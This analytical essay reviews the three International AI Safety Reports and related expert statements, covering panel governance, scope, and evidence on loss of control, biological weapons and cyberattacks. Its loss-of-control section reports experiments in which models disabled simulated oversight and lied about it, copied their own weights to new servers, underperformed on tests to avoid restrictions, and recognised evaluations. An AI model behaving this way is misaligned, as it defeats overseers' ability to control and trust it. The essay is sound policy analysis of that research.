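The objection had more effect on the next edition. In January 2025 Seoighe told Silicon Republic (*‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks*, 2025) that Ireland had raised human rights in earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had dealt with it in later ones. His wording suggests that he thought the secretariat, more than the Chair, handled complaints. He also seemed to have accepted the tone, explaining that the report focused on what could go wrong and left the choice of rules to policymakers.

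Seoighe described himself as a conduit for Irish researchers, and one of them, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, joined the 2025 report. He said she was in the core writing group, but the contributor lists describe her as a Senior Adviser, as does digitalpolicy.ie's *2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026), from her research centre. Nobody has said that Bengio appointed her because of the Irish complaint, though Ireland had one name in the interim report and two in the next.

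The 2026 report then moved away from the subjects Seoighe had raised. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limit it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They drop bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 report had covered, and leave human rights and fairness largely to other assessments such as the UN Panel's. Bengio writes in the foreword that he narrowed the scope after extensive consultation. There is a decent case for this, because a report on everything would be shallow and the UN was about to cover the wider ground. But it also shows why control of scope matters more than control of wording, since a panel member can't argue over a paragraph on human rights if the report has no chapter on the subject.

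Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 report lists an appendix of differing views in its contents. This is only weak evidence that the panel was happy with the reports, since the rules also allow dissent in footnotes and an official may prefer to complain in private. The contributors to the 2025 report write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they don't say who disagrees with whom.

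### From 75 experts to more than 100

The team grew with each edition. The writer counts below include the lead writers and, for the interim and 2025 reports, the Scientific Lead.

| | Interim report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, as announced | 75 | 96 | over 100 |
| Writers | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Senior Advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Countries on the panel | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Organisations on the panel | EU, UN | EU, UN, OECD | EU, UN, OECD |
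| Companies listed as reviewers | none | 14 | 18 |

The OECD is an organization of mostly rich countries that does a lot of economic and policy research. The United States is the missing country in 2026.

The published counts of experts include both people who wrote the report and people who commented on it. The 96 experts of 2025 were Bengio, 30 writers, 32 Senior Advisers and 33 panel members, so about two-thirds had advisory roles. The 2026 press release on PR Newswire nevertheless describes that year's report as "authored by" more than 100 independent experts. The report's catalogue entry credits 92 people, including Bengio, which suggests that the larger figure includes some of the outside reviewers.

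"Independent" also needs some care, because about half the panel worked for governments, state agencies or international organisations. Judging by the affiliations in the contributor lists, this was true of 16 of the 32 members in the interim report and 18 of the 33 in the 2025 report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a list of the panel with job titles, shows that in July 2025 the American member was a lawyer at the Commerce Department and the Turkish member was the industry ministry's director general for EU and foreign relations. The list also gives South Korea's member, a Seoul engineering professor, the same job title as Nigeria's, presumably by mistake. Australia's seat was empty at the time, and its government later appointed Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national research agency.

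Officials are useful on such a panel because they know what a ministry can do with a finding and can take the report to their own governments. Under the British list, they are expected to "share and promote" the findings at home. This is in tension with their job as reviewers, since someone who will have to promote a report has less reason to criticize it.

Bengio explains in a note in the interim report that the team excluded the private sector at first "to avoid conflicts of interest". There was an exception, because Japan had nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony to the panel. The exclusion had a drawback, since the firms that build the most advanced models know things about them that no university does. Bengio acknowledged in the same note that these firms had driven most of the recent progress. He invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition.

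Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the 2025 report. OpenAI was not listed as a reviewer that year but was in 2026. Zhipu, the only Chinese company listed in 2025, was not listed in 2026. Civil society groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, also reviewed both full editions. Bengio and colleagues say the writers considered the feedback and used it "where appropriate".

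The UK government wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 report, and in the same paragraph thanked industry leaders for their valuable input. It presumably meant that neither companies nor governments had a veto, which is true. But companies could still have influenced the content, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind commented on chapters about the dangers of products like their own. The reports name the companies but don't print their comments, so readers can't check whether any company got a passage softened. Publishing the comments with the writers' replies would settle that and take little work.

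The rules also call for openness about contributors' interests. The reports print each person's employer and note, for instance, that Pascale Fung advised the team before taking a job at Meta, but a university affiliation may reveal little about who else pays a researcher. None of the three reports lists a section for declarations of interest in its contents, though the *Science* paper had disclosed its authors' investments and board seats.

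### "Backed by 30 countries"

In December 2025 the report's official website described the 2025 edition as "backed by 30 countries and international organisations" (copied by the blog intltechventures, 2025). Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, had told a parliamentary committee chair that it showed significant progress "towards an international consensus" on AI's risks and capabilities.

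The disclaimer in that report is much more reserved, stating that the text represents neither its contributors' views nor any government's. Taken literally, this would mean that the text did not represent Bengio's views, even though he had the final say over all of it. The 2026 report corrects this by adding the word "necessarily" to the disclaimer.

Of the 30 countries that backed the project, all but one had attended the Bletchley summit and agreed there to support it. The exception was New Zealand, which the British statement doesn't list among the participants and which sent a nominee later. The countries nominated panel members and received drafts. A few ministers also wrote forewords, one from Britain and one from the country hosting the next summit: South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. In these forewords, the ministers praise the project and stress the need for cooperation,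 but they don't commit their governments to any particular finding, such as one about biological weapons.

Nominees from 30 countries had a chance to object to any sentence in the report, but that doesn't mean 30 countries agree with it. Their review still matters, because China's nominee was a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and America's was an official, and few documents on AI risk have passed review by nominees from both countries. However, a nominee's silence is much weaker evidence of agreement than a government's signature, and it may only mean that the nominee didn't read the passage closely.

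The team has become more cautious on this point. In late 2025 it began to publish short updates between the main reports. The second of these, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), states that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. The 2026 report repeats this statement, which does not appear in the front pages of the 2025 report. The 2026 press release makes a weaker version of the website's "backed by" claim, in which the panel of nominees, rather than the countries, backs the report.

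### Old rules and the next edition

The February 2024 rules required that they be reviewed and updated before any further report. The paragraphs on the Chair's powers and the panel's rights cover only the interim report and the edition that followed it, so, read strictly, those paragraphs lapsed in January 2025.

No revised version of the rules seems to have appeared. The web page that hosts them, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), has a change log running to July 2025 that records only a new list of panel members. The 2026 report describes much the same process as before, so everybody appears to have carried on under the old arrangement. This did no obvious harm, but a panel member who wanted to dissent in 2026 had no published rule in force to cite, and the report's description of its process doesn't mention a right to have differing views noted.

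Britain was meant to host the secretariat only temporarily. After the 2025 report, the participating countries agreed that Britain would keep it until they found a long-term international home, and that Bengio would stay on as Chair for 2025. Pouget and colleagues had suggested three possible homes in 2024. They saw the international network of AI safety institutes as the natural successor, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had done similar work but was too exclusive. The International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies, was less politically contentious but had less secure funding. None of them has taken over, and Britain's AI Security Institute still provided the secretariat when the 2026 report came out.

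Nobody appears to have announced a third edition by early December 2026. At the Delhi summit in February, Bengio said he was committed to supporting such reporting, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), but that is a personal promise rather than a plan. Every edition so far has come out shortly before or during a summit, and a new one would fit the next summit, which *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) reports is due in 2027. But Bengio now also co-chairs the UN Panel, and governments may question why they need two reports led by the same person.

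If there is a third edition, it may test the ban on recommendations. In Delhi, Bengio and Nelson both argued that something was missing between the scientific evidence and lawmaking. Bengio suggested that scientists could set out possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing among them. Ministers would probably find this more useful than another account of what researchers don't know. But under the 2024 rules, the Chair would have to decide which policies to include, and whether a halt to development was one of them.

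## What do the International AI Safety Reports say about extreme risk?

The International AI Safety Report says in all three editions that experts disagree about whether people could lose control of AI, and it never estimates the probability. However, the evidence about what AI systems can do grew between May 2024 and February 2026. It grew most for cyberattacks, less for biological weapons and least for loss of control.

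### Loss of control

In the interim report, Bengio defines loss of control as a situation where society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even once they are clearly causing harm. He lists economic pressure to hand decisions to machines as one cause.

In the 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss of control. In "passive" loss of control, people hand over important decisions and stop checking them, because the system is too fast or opaque to check or because they trust it. In "active" loss of control, the system hides what it is doing or resists shutdown. The rest of their section is about the active kind, which researchers have studied more, and they list the passive kind among the gaps in the evidence. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reduced the passive kind to a footnote and covered part of it in a section on human autonomy.

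This omission matters because delegation under competitive pressure was the most convincing route to disaster in the *Science* paper. It is understandable, since a review can only summarise existing research, but a minister could finish the 2026 section believing that loss of control happens only when an AI disobeys.

| | Interim report, 2024 | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
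| Expert views on likelihood | implausible, likely, or of low likelihood but severe enough to consider | implausible, likely, or of modest likelihood but severe enough to warrant attention | implausible, or likely enough to merit attention because of the severity |
| Risk from existing systems | not significant | no meaningful risk of active loss of control | early signs of relevant capabilities, but too weak |
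| Main evidence | mathematical models and a few case studies | the same, plus tests of OpenAI's o1 model | laboratory experiments on newer models |

The row on likelihood changed in two ways, and neither change is explained in the reports. "Low" became "modest" in 2025. The 2026 report no longer has a separate group for experts who think loss of control is likely. It puts them with everyone who thinks the risk deserves attention, so the same group could include a researcher who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 60%. The reports don't give the number of experts who hold each view, so readers can't tell whether those who call the risk implausible are a small minority or half the field.

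The 2025 report comes closest to a forecast. It says that if AI progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out AI becoming capable of undermining human control within several years, but that this is unlikely if progress is slower. This is useful to governments because it identifies the pace of AI progress as the thing to watch. The 2026 report's section on the subject has no equivalent forecast and calls the timeline uncertain.

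A smaller change is in how the reports describe the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In the interim report, Bengio noted that several hundred AI researchers had signed it "though without explicitly referring to loss of control", and added that scientists' opinions can't replace research. The 2025 report presents loss of control as one of the concerns that led people to sign. That concern probably did motivate many signatories, including Bengio, but the statement gives no reasons, so the interim report's caveat was more accurate.

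The evidence improved a good deal. In 2024 much of it was mathematical. Several theorems suggest that a capable agent with almost any goal would gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help it reach that goal. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if it has been switched off. Bengio warned that most of this work assumes a goal picked at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over what their systems aim at. The 2025 report was blunter, saying that some key mathematical models "wrongly assume" that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training.

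By 2026, the reports cited experiments instead of theorems. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another experiment, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

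Because researchers wrote the instructions and created the opportunities, these experiments show that models can behave in these ways but not how often they would in ordinary use. The models also failed at basic steps. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, they could obtain computing power fairly well, but current models can't reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require, which a system would have to pass to spread on its own.

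By 2026, models also often recognised when they were being tested. A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model may act differently once it is in use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. This also weakens their judgement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, which depends partly on the same kind of test.

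The International AI Safety Report 2026 also adds a third condition for disaster. Besides having the necessary capabilities and a tendency to use them, a system must be deployed where it has the opportunity, such as in a power grid or on a cloud computing platform. Governments can do more about this condition than about the other two, because they can restrict what a system has access to without first understanding how it reasons.

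### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

In the interim report of May 2024, Bengio wrote that AI did "not present a clear current threat" in biology. The few available studies gave no clear sign that a model helped a malicious person more than the internet did. The report didn't assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks because there was too little research.

The January 2025 report says that a model had sometimes written better plans for producing biological weapons than experts with internet access, and that one company had raised its rating of the risk from "low" to "medium". The 2026 report cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. It also highlights that companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

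The phrase "couldn't rule out" reflects the limits of the companies' tests as much as the danger of their models. OpenAI called its safeguards precautionary and said it lacked "definitive evidence", and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold either. The change was therefore partly in the burden of proof. Companies had begun to ask whether anyone could show that a model was safe, which is roughly what the *Science* paper recommended.

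The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others with only the internet. Early studies found small effects or none. A newer one found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks resembling steps towards a biological weapon. But Anthropic ran that study itself, and the writers say that larger studies are needed to confirm such results. Experts still disagree about how much the difficulty of getting equipment and materials would hinder a novice with good instructions.

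Chatbot safeguards wouldn't help with specialised biological tools, many of which anyone can download. One survey cited in the 2026 report found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Researchers have also used a biological AI model to design a heavily modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people.

Across the reports, the wording on cyberattacks firmed up the most. The interim report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated attacks, and gave only modest examples, such as breaking into a very insecure website. The 2025 report said state-sponsored hackers were "actively exploring" AI. The 2026 report cited "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers were using it. One developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people intervening only at critical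 decisions.

This evidence accumulated faster because attacks leave traces that companies can investigate. However, much of it comes from AI developers and security firms, and it doesn't show that AI has increased the total damage. An increase in recorded attacks could reflect better detection. All three editions also leave open whether AI will help attackers more than defenders.

The 2026 summary overstates one result. It describes an AI agent that identified 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", but according to the chapter, competition organisers had planted those vulnerabilities. The agent also found some unplanted ones, but the share it missed is unknown.

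### The evidence dilemma

The interim report ends by appealing to the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify action before the proof is complete. Bengio used it to argue that resources are urgently needed to understand and address the risks. The 2025 report instead describes the problem mainly as an "evidence dilemma", a choice between acting early on limited evidence and waiting for more. The change suits a report that is not allowed to recommend policies, because the dilemma presents the risks of both choices.

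AI capabilities change within months, while researchers need longer to measure the effects and legislators need years to pass a law. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 35-fold in three years. If a law took three years to draft and bring into force, agents that could do half-hour tasks at the start would be able to do tasks of nearly 18 hours by the time it took effect.

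The evidence dilemma shows that waiting for more evidence is also a decision, and that it can do harm. This is a good answer to politicians, who often treat waiting as the cautious position. The argument is strongest for irreversible harms, since evidence that arrives after a pandemic has started is of little use for preventing it.

But a government can't choose a policy from the dilemma alone. The dilemma applies equally to a rule requiring companies to report accidents and to a ban on training large models, although the ban would be harder to reverse. It also applies to almost any new technology. To choose a policy, a minister needs some idea of how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how much the policy would help, and the reports provide little of this information for extreme risks.

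Treating missing evidence as part of the case for concern is also risky. If researchers find signs of danger, a government should worry, and if they find none, the evidence may not have arrived yet. Both can be true, but anyone who reasons this way needs to say in advance what result would reassure them. The 2025 forecast about rapid and slower progress came close to specifying such a result.

The choice is less stark than the word "dilemma" suggests, because some measures produce evidence. Incident reporting and outside access to models would help a government whether the danger turned out to be large or small. Bengio and colleagues say that early warning systems that trigger safeguards when new evidence appears may reduce the dilemma. The 2026 report describes the risk of acting early more harshly than the 2025 report did, changing "ineffective or unnecessary" to "ineffective or even harmful".

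### Gaps, scenarios and forecasts

Both full editions list what researchers don't know about each risk. These lists are among the most useful parts of the reports because research funders can act on them. They also show that some gaps are closing slowly. The 2025 report called for analysis of which capabilities an AI system would need to escape control, and the 2026 report still reported a lack of detailed threat modelling.

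More funding would help to close gaps in the evidence only up to a point, and some may never close. A realistic test of whether AI helps people to make a biological weapon could break national security laws or the treaty that bans such weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and much of the remaining evidence is classified.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 adds four scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, developed with the OECD, and gives each a historical parallel.

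| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | quick at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable | the speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | a useful assistant | the discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | an expert collaborator on month-long digital tasks | the growth in computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | as capable as people, or more so, at cognitive work | DNA sequencing |

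Bengio and colleagues give no probabilities for the four scenarios. They call all four plausible and say that experts have little consensus on which is most likely. Leaving out probabilities is honest, but it limits the scenarios' use, since a government that prepares equally for stagnation and for machines that match human workers will prepare badly for both. The scenarios are more useful for checking existing plans. A ministry can ask whether its policy would still make sense in the fourth scenario.

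Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, expected AI to use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030 in the median scenario. In a separate pilot study, AI forecasting experts estimated a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while skilled general forecasters estimated 8%. The general forecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

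The 2026 report gives ministers an estimate of AI's electricity use but not of the chance of a catastrophe, and its sections on loss of control, biological weapons and cyberattacks contain no comparable figure for the harm itself. The omission is partly justified, because forecasters have no record of past AI catastrophes to check themselves against. But a range of estimates, with the reasons behind them, would still have been more informative than "varies greatly".

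Even the more technical projections need careful reading. A summary box in the 2026 report says that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but the text that follows says about 3,000-fold. Five-fold annual growth would produce the first figure in three years and roughly the second in five, but the report doesn't explain the difference.

### What the contributors agree on

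The strongest claim of agreement is in the conclusion of the 2026 report, where Bengio and colleagues write that "there is a high degree of convergence" on core findings. They then list three: AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and techniques for managing risk are improving but insufficient.

None of these three findings mentions extinction, loss of control or any other particular harm, so a researcher who thinks human extinction by AI is absurd could accept them all. According to the sentence just before the claim, contributors differ on how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. They therefore agree on what has happened so far but disagree about what comes next, which is the part that matters most for extreme risk.

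Similarly, in the 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues describe a "broad consensus" about which research questions it would be helpful to make progress on, including how fast AI will advance and how its models work internally.

### Fewer risks in 2026

The 2025 report has 13 sections on particular risks, and the 2026 report has eight. The 2026 report drops the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration, and the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't. It adds one on human autonomy, which covers people's growing reliance on AI and on artificial companions.

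Bengio and colleagues justify the focus on "emerging risks" by saying that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest. That is reasonable, but they applied it unevenly. The 2025 report had listed fake intimate images, AI scams and bias among the harms that were already well established, yet they kept the first two and dropped bias.

Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control made up three of 13 risk sections in the 2025 report and three of eight in the 2026 report. Their share grew because the 2026 report dropped sections on other risks, so the increase doesn't show that scientists had become more worried about extreme risk. In his note to the interim report, Bengio had promised more on the environment and on the divide between countries. Both topics had their own sections in 2025 but not in 2026.

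### How quickly the findings dated

OpenAI announced its o3 results after the 2025 report was written, so the report was already out of date when it appeared. In his Chair's note, Bengio wrote that o3's results were a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, one he had thought out of reach until recently. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written, but said there was no evidence yet of o3's real-world effects.

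The team published two short Key Updates in late 2025, evidently because a yearly report was too slow. The first Key Update, in October, attributed recent progress mainly to new ways of training models to reason step by step and to giving them more computing power while they answer. The second, in November, covered safeguards, including developers' precautions against biological misuse. The 2026 report repeats both points.

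That report has aged quickly too. Bengio and colleagues write in its opening pages that AI agents can "reliably complete" some software tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" means about 80% of the time, which they later say is probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions. At a 50% success rate, the task length rises to just over two hours. They expected agents to complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if the trend continued.

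By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Extending the seven-month trend by one year gives task lengths of about 100 minutes at the stricter success rate and about seven hours at the looser one, so progress seems to have at least kept up with the trend.

This progress has greatly weakened one reason the International AI Safety Report 2026 gave for thinking AI could not yet escape human control, which was that agents reliably failed on longer tasks. To escape, a system would still need to evade monitoring and survive attempts to shut it down, and success at programming doesn't prove that it could do either.

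## Which other joint statements have senior academics led?

Bengio left policy recommendations out of the International AI Safety Report, as governments had asked, but he and several of his *Science* co-authors have made many elsewhere. Since October 2023 they have signed a series of joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists and steered two editions of a research agenda that Singapore organised. California's governor sought advice mostly from other people. Their report was milder about catastrophe than the scientists' statements, and it is the only one of these documents that clearly shaped a law.

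### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang brought Western and Chinese researchers together at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Each of the five meetings so far has produced a joint statement.

| Meeting | Partners | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Ditchley Foundation, Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI | register powerful models and shut down any that cross agreed limits |
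| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | five "red lines" |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | emergency plans, safety cases, ways to check other countries' claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | safeguards against AI systems that deceive their developers |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

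The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that aims to reduce extreme AI risk, runs the dialogues. It began as a project of FAR.AI, a research organisation, and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The first three meetings took place before those grants, so they must have had other funding. Researchers who dismiss extreme risk are unlikely to attend meetings run by a group with this aim, so the statements can't show how common their view is.

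At Ditchley, 19 people signed a statement calling for compulsory registration of models above a certain capability, outside audits, and the same one-third share of research spending for safety as in the *Science* paper. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the statement in English and Chinese. In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while in the Chinese version they believe that it will. The difference is probably a translator's choice, but people signed a stronger or weaker claim depending on which version they read.

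The Beijing statement is the most specific of the five. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories say that no AI system should:

- be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people have expressly agreed and are helping;
- take actions that "unduly" increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
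- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

Three of these lines forbid an ability, not just an act. For example, a system that could copy itself would cross the line even if it had never done so. The line on power is the vaguest, because the statement doesn't specify how much influence is undue. To enforce the lines, the signatories want governments to register large models and training runs, and developers to prove that their systems will stay within the limits. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

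That penalty would work only if rival governments could check on each other, a problem the Venice meeting took up six months later. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes funds for research on verification, such as devices on AI chips that would let one state confirm another's claims about its training runs. It also calls for developers to submit a quantitative safety case that would convince the scientific community. With today's tests, this would be even harder to produce than the safety case in the *Science* paper.

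By the time of the Shanghai statement, the signatories were citing evidence as well as future dangers. They wrote that some existing AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at control. The red lines also appeared again in that statement, as "Global Verifiable Red Lines", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

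The London statement, given in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is mostly about criminals and terrorists. Loss of control appears only near the end, as one of the later risks the world should prepare for. The signatories forecast that within a year, groups with minimal capacity will gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. Such testable forecasts are rare in these documents. The proposals are also more immediately practical than those in the other statements. The signatories want governments to harden hospitals, power grids and water systems, delay the release of models with dangerous cyber capabilities, and make companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders.

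Oddly, the signatories don't mention the Beijing red lines. According to Tsinghua AIR, they say that some AI systems can now carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and that AI gives substantial help with virology protocols. If so, AI has come close to the red lines on cyberattacks and weapons, and may have crossed them. The signatories don't say that it has, or explain why it hasn't. Part of the problem is that the Beijing statement set no thresholds for "substantially" or "serious", so a system can approach a line for years without anyone having to say it has crossed it.

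The London statement's English text and official Chinese translation give different figures for what is at stake. The English figures are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese figures are hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Readers shouldn't treat either pair as an estimate.

There is little evidence that the statements have affected policy. In Beijing, the scientists discussed the risks on the first day, agreed on the statement, and presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, describes the officials as enthusiastic but doesn't name them or mention any promise. No government has adopted the five red lines as a set. The meetings may matter more as a channel of communication. The Shanghai signatories included Anthropic's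 Sam Bowman and two members of a Chinese research academy that advises the industry ministry, and such people have few other chances to agree on a text about losing control of AI.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, Singapore's government convened more than 100 people from 11 countries at the Singapore Conference on AI to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says the aim was to find research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable". Officials from Singapore's media and technology regulator helped coordinate the writing.

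A committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell and Song, drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) from the International AI Safety Report and research agendas by companies and institutes. Participants in the meeting commented in writing and in person, and the coordinators revised the text over several rounds. The document came out on 8 May, less than two weeks after the meeting. There was no vote, and the people named are listed as contributors rather than signatories, which commits them to less.

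The list includes both Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who is better known for work on the harms AI already causes. It also includes staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Tegmark and colleagues admit that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and they treat the disagreement as a reason to do more research. If one researcher puts the chance at 1% and another at 50%, they can't sign the same statement about the size of the risk, but both can sign one saying that it should be measured better. The first would hope to show that there is little to prevent, while the second would hope to learn how to prevent the disaster.

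Companies and governments could also agree on some measures without giving up much. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information because a crash hurts both, and Tegmark and colleagues look for similar "areas of mutual interest" in AI. These include setting common thresholds for unacceptable risk and having developers warn others when they find that a new system could help criminals worldwide. However, they note that methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share.

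Agreement may also have been easier because the document sorts research topics into groups without ranking them or dividing a budget between them, so nobody had to accept that their own subject mattered less. Many of the contributors would themselves do the research, and researchers rarely oppose more funding for their field.

The topics fall into three areas, which are easiest to see with an example. Imagine an AI agent that manages hospital appointments.

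Risk assessment covers finding out what harm the agent could do and how likely that harm is. Researchers might test whether the agent can be tricked into revealing patient records, or run trials to see what happens when real patients use it.

**Development** covers building an agent that people can trust. Its designers have to specify what they want, check that this is what the hospital needs, build the agent and verify that it meets the specification.

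**Control** covers what happens after the hospital starts using the agent: watching it, stepping in when it misbehaves, and preparing the wider health system for failures. The three areas are layers of defence, so a later one can catch what an earlier one missed.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) updated the agenda after a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The contributors now included people from Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The new edition makes society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse a separate area, because growing numbers of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that an agent should have access only to what its task requires and that people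 should be able to interrupt it.

Contributors to the second edition are asked to accept rather stronger claims about danger. That section no longer includes the 2025 passage on expert disagreement over loss of control. In its place, Casper and Mindermann report "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species on the internet. They also say that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible "within months or years". Some of this reflects better evidence, since they cite new experiments on systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown. But they caution that these experiments concern single components of the problem and that assessing loss of control still mostly depends on prediction, so they could have kept the sentence about disagreement.

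These research agendas still include the possibility that people gradually lose control as AI systems gain economic and political influence. The 2026 International AI Safety Report reduced this possibility to a footnote, but a research agenda can include it because it can list questions that nobody has studied much.

The first edition's main visible result is that it led to a second. Casper and Mindermann say that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces spending on safety, so the agenda has not shifted much funding. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. This seriously limits what any research agenda can achieve. If companies already neglect methods that work, discovering more is only part of the answer, and incentives are a matter of policy, which both editions leave out.

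### The California report

California's report originated in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a state bill intended to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He asked Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead a study. Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work on image recognition helped start the current wave of AI, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Chayes is a dean at Berkeley. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

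Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. All 23 contributors, including the three leaders, came from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie. They released a draft in March and took comments from outside reviewers, including Bengio and Narayanan. The final version has a chapter on the criticisms they received and the changes they made. The International AI Safety Report has no such chapter, although it has a far larger staff.

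None of the report's three leaders was known for warning about extinction, and the report discusses extreme risk in only a few careful sentences. According to the report, powerful AI without safeguards could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms", though experts disagree about how probable this is. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that California needs to prepare anyway because early choices about a technology are hard to undo, and they give the early internet as an example.

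Most of their argument is about what should count as evidence. They say it includes not only observed harm but also simulations, tests in which people try to make a system misbehave, and the history of other industries. This is their response to legislators who might reasonably object to regulating a harm nobody has seen. It is also their answer to the evidence dilemma, and it is more useful than the dilemma itself because a government can use it to decide what to collect while it waits. However, simulations and historical parallels can mislead, and anyone can pick the parallel that suits them. Somebody who compares AI to the early internet will want lighter rules than somebody who compares it to nuclear power.

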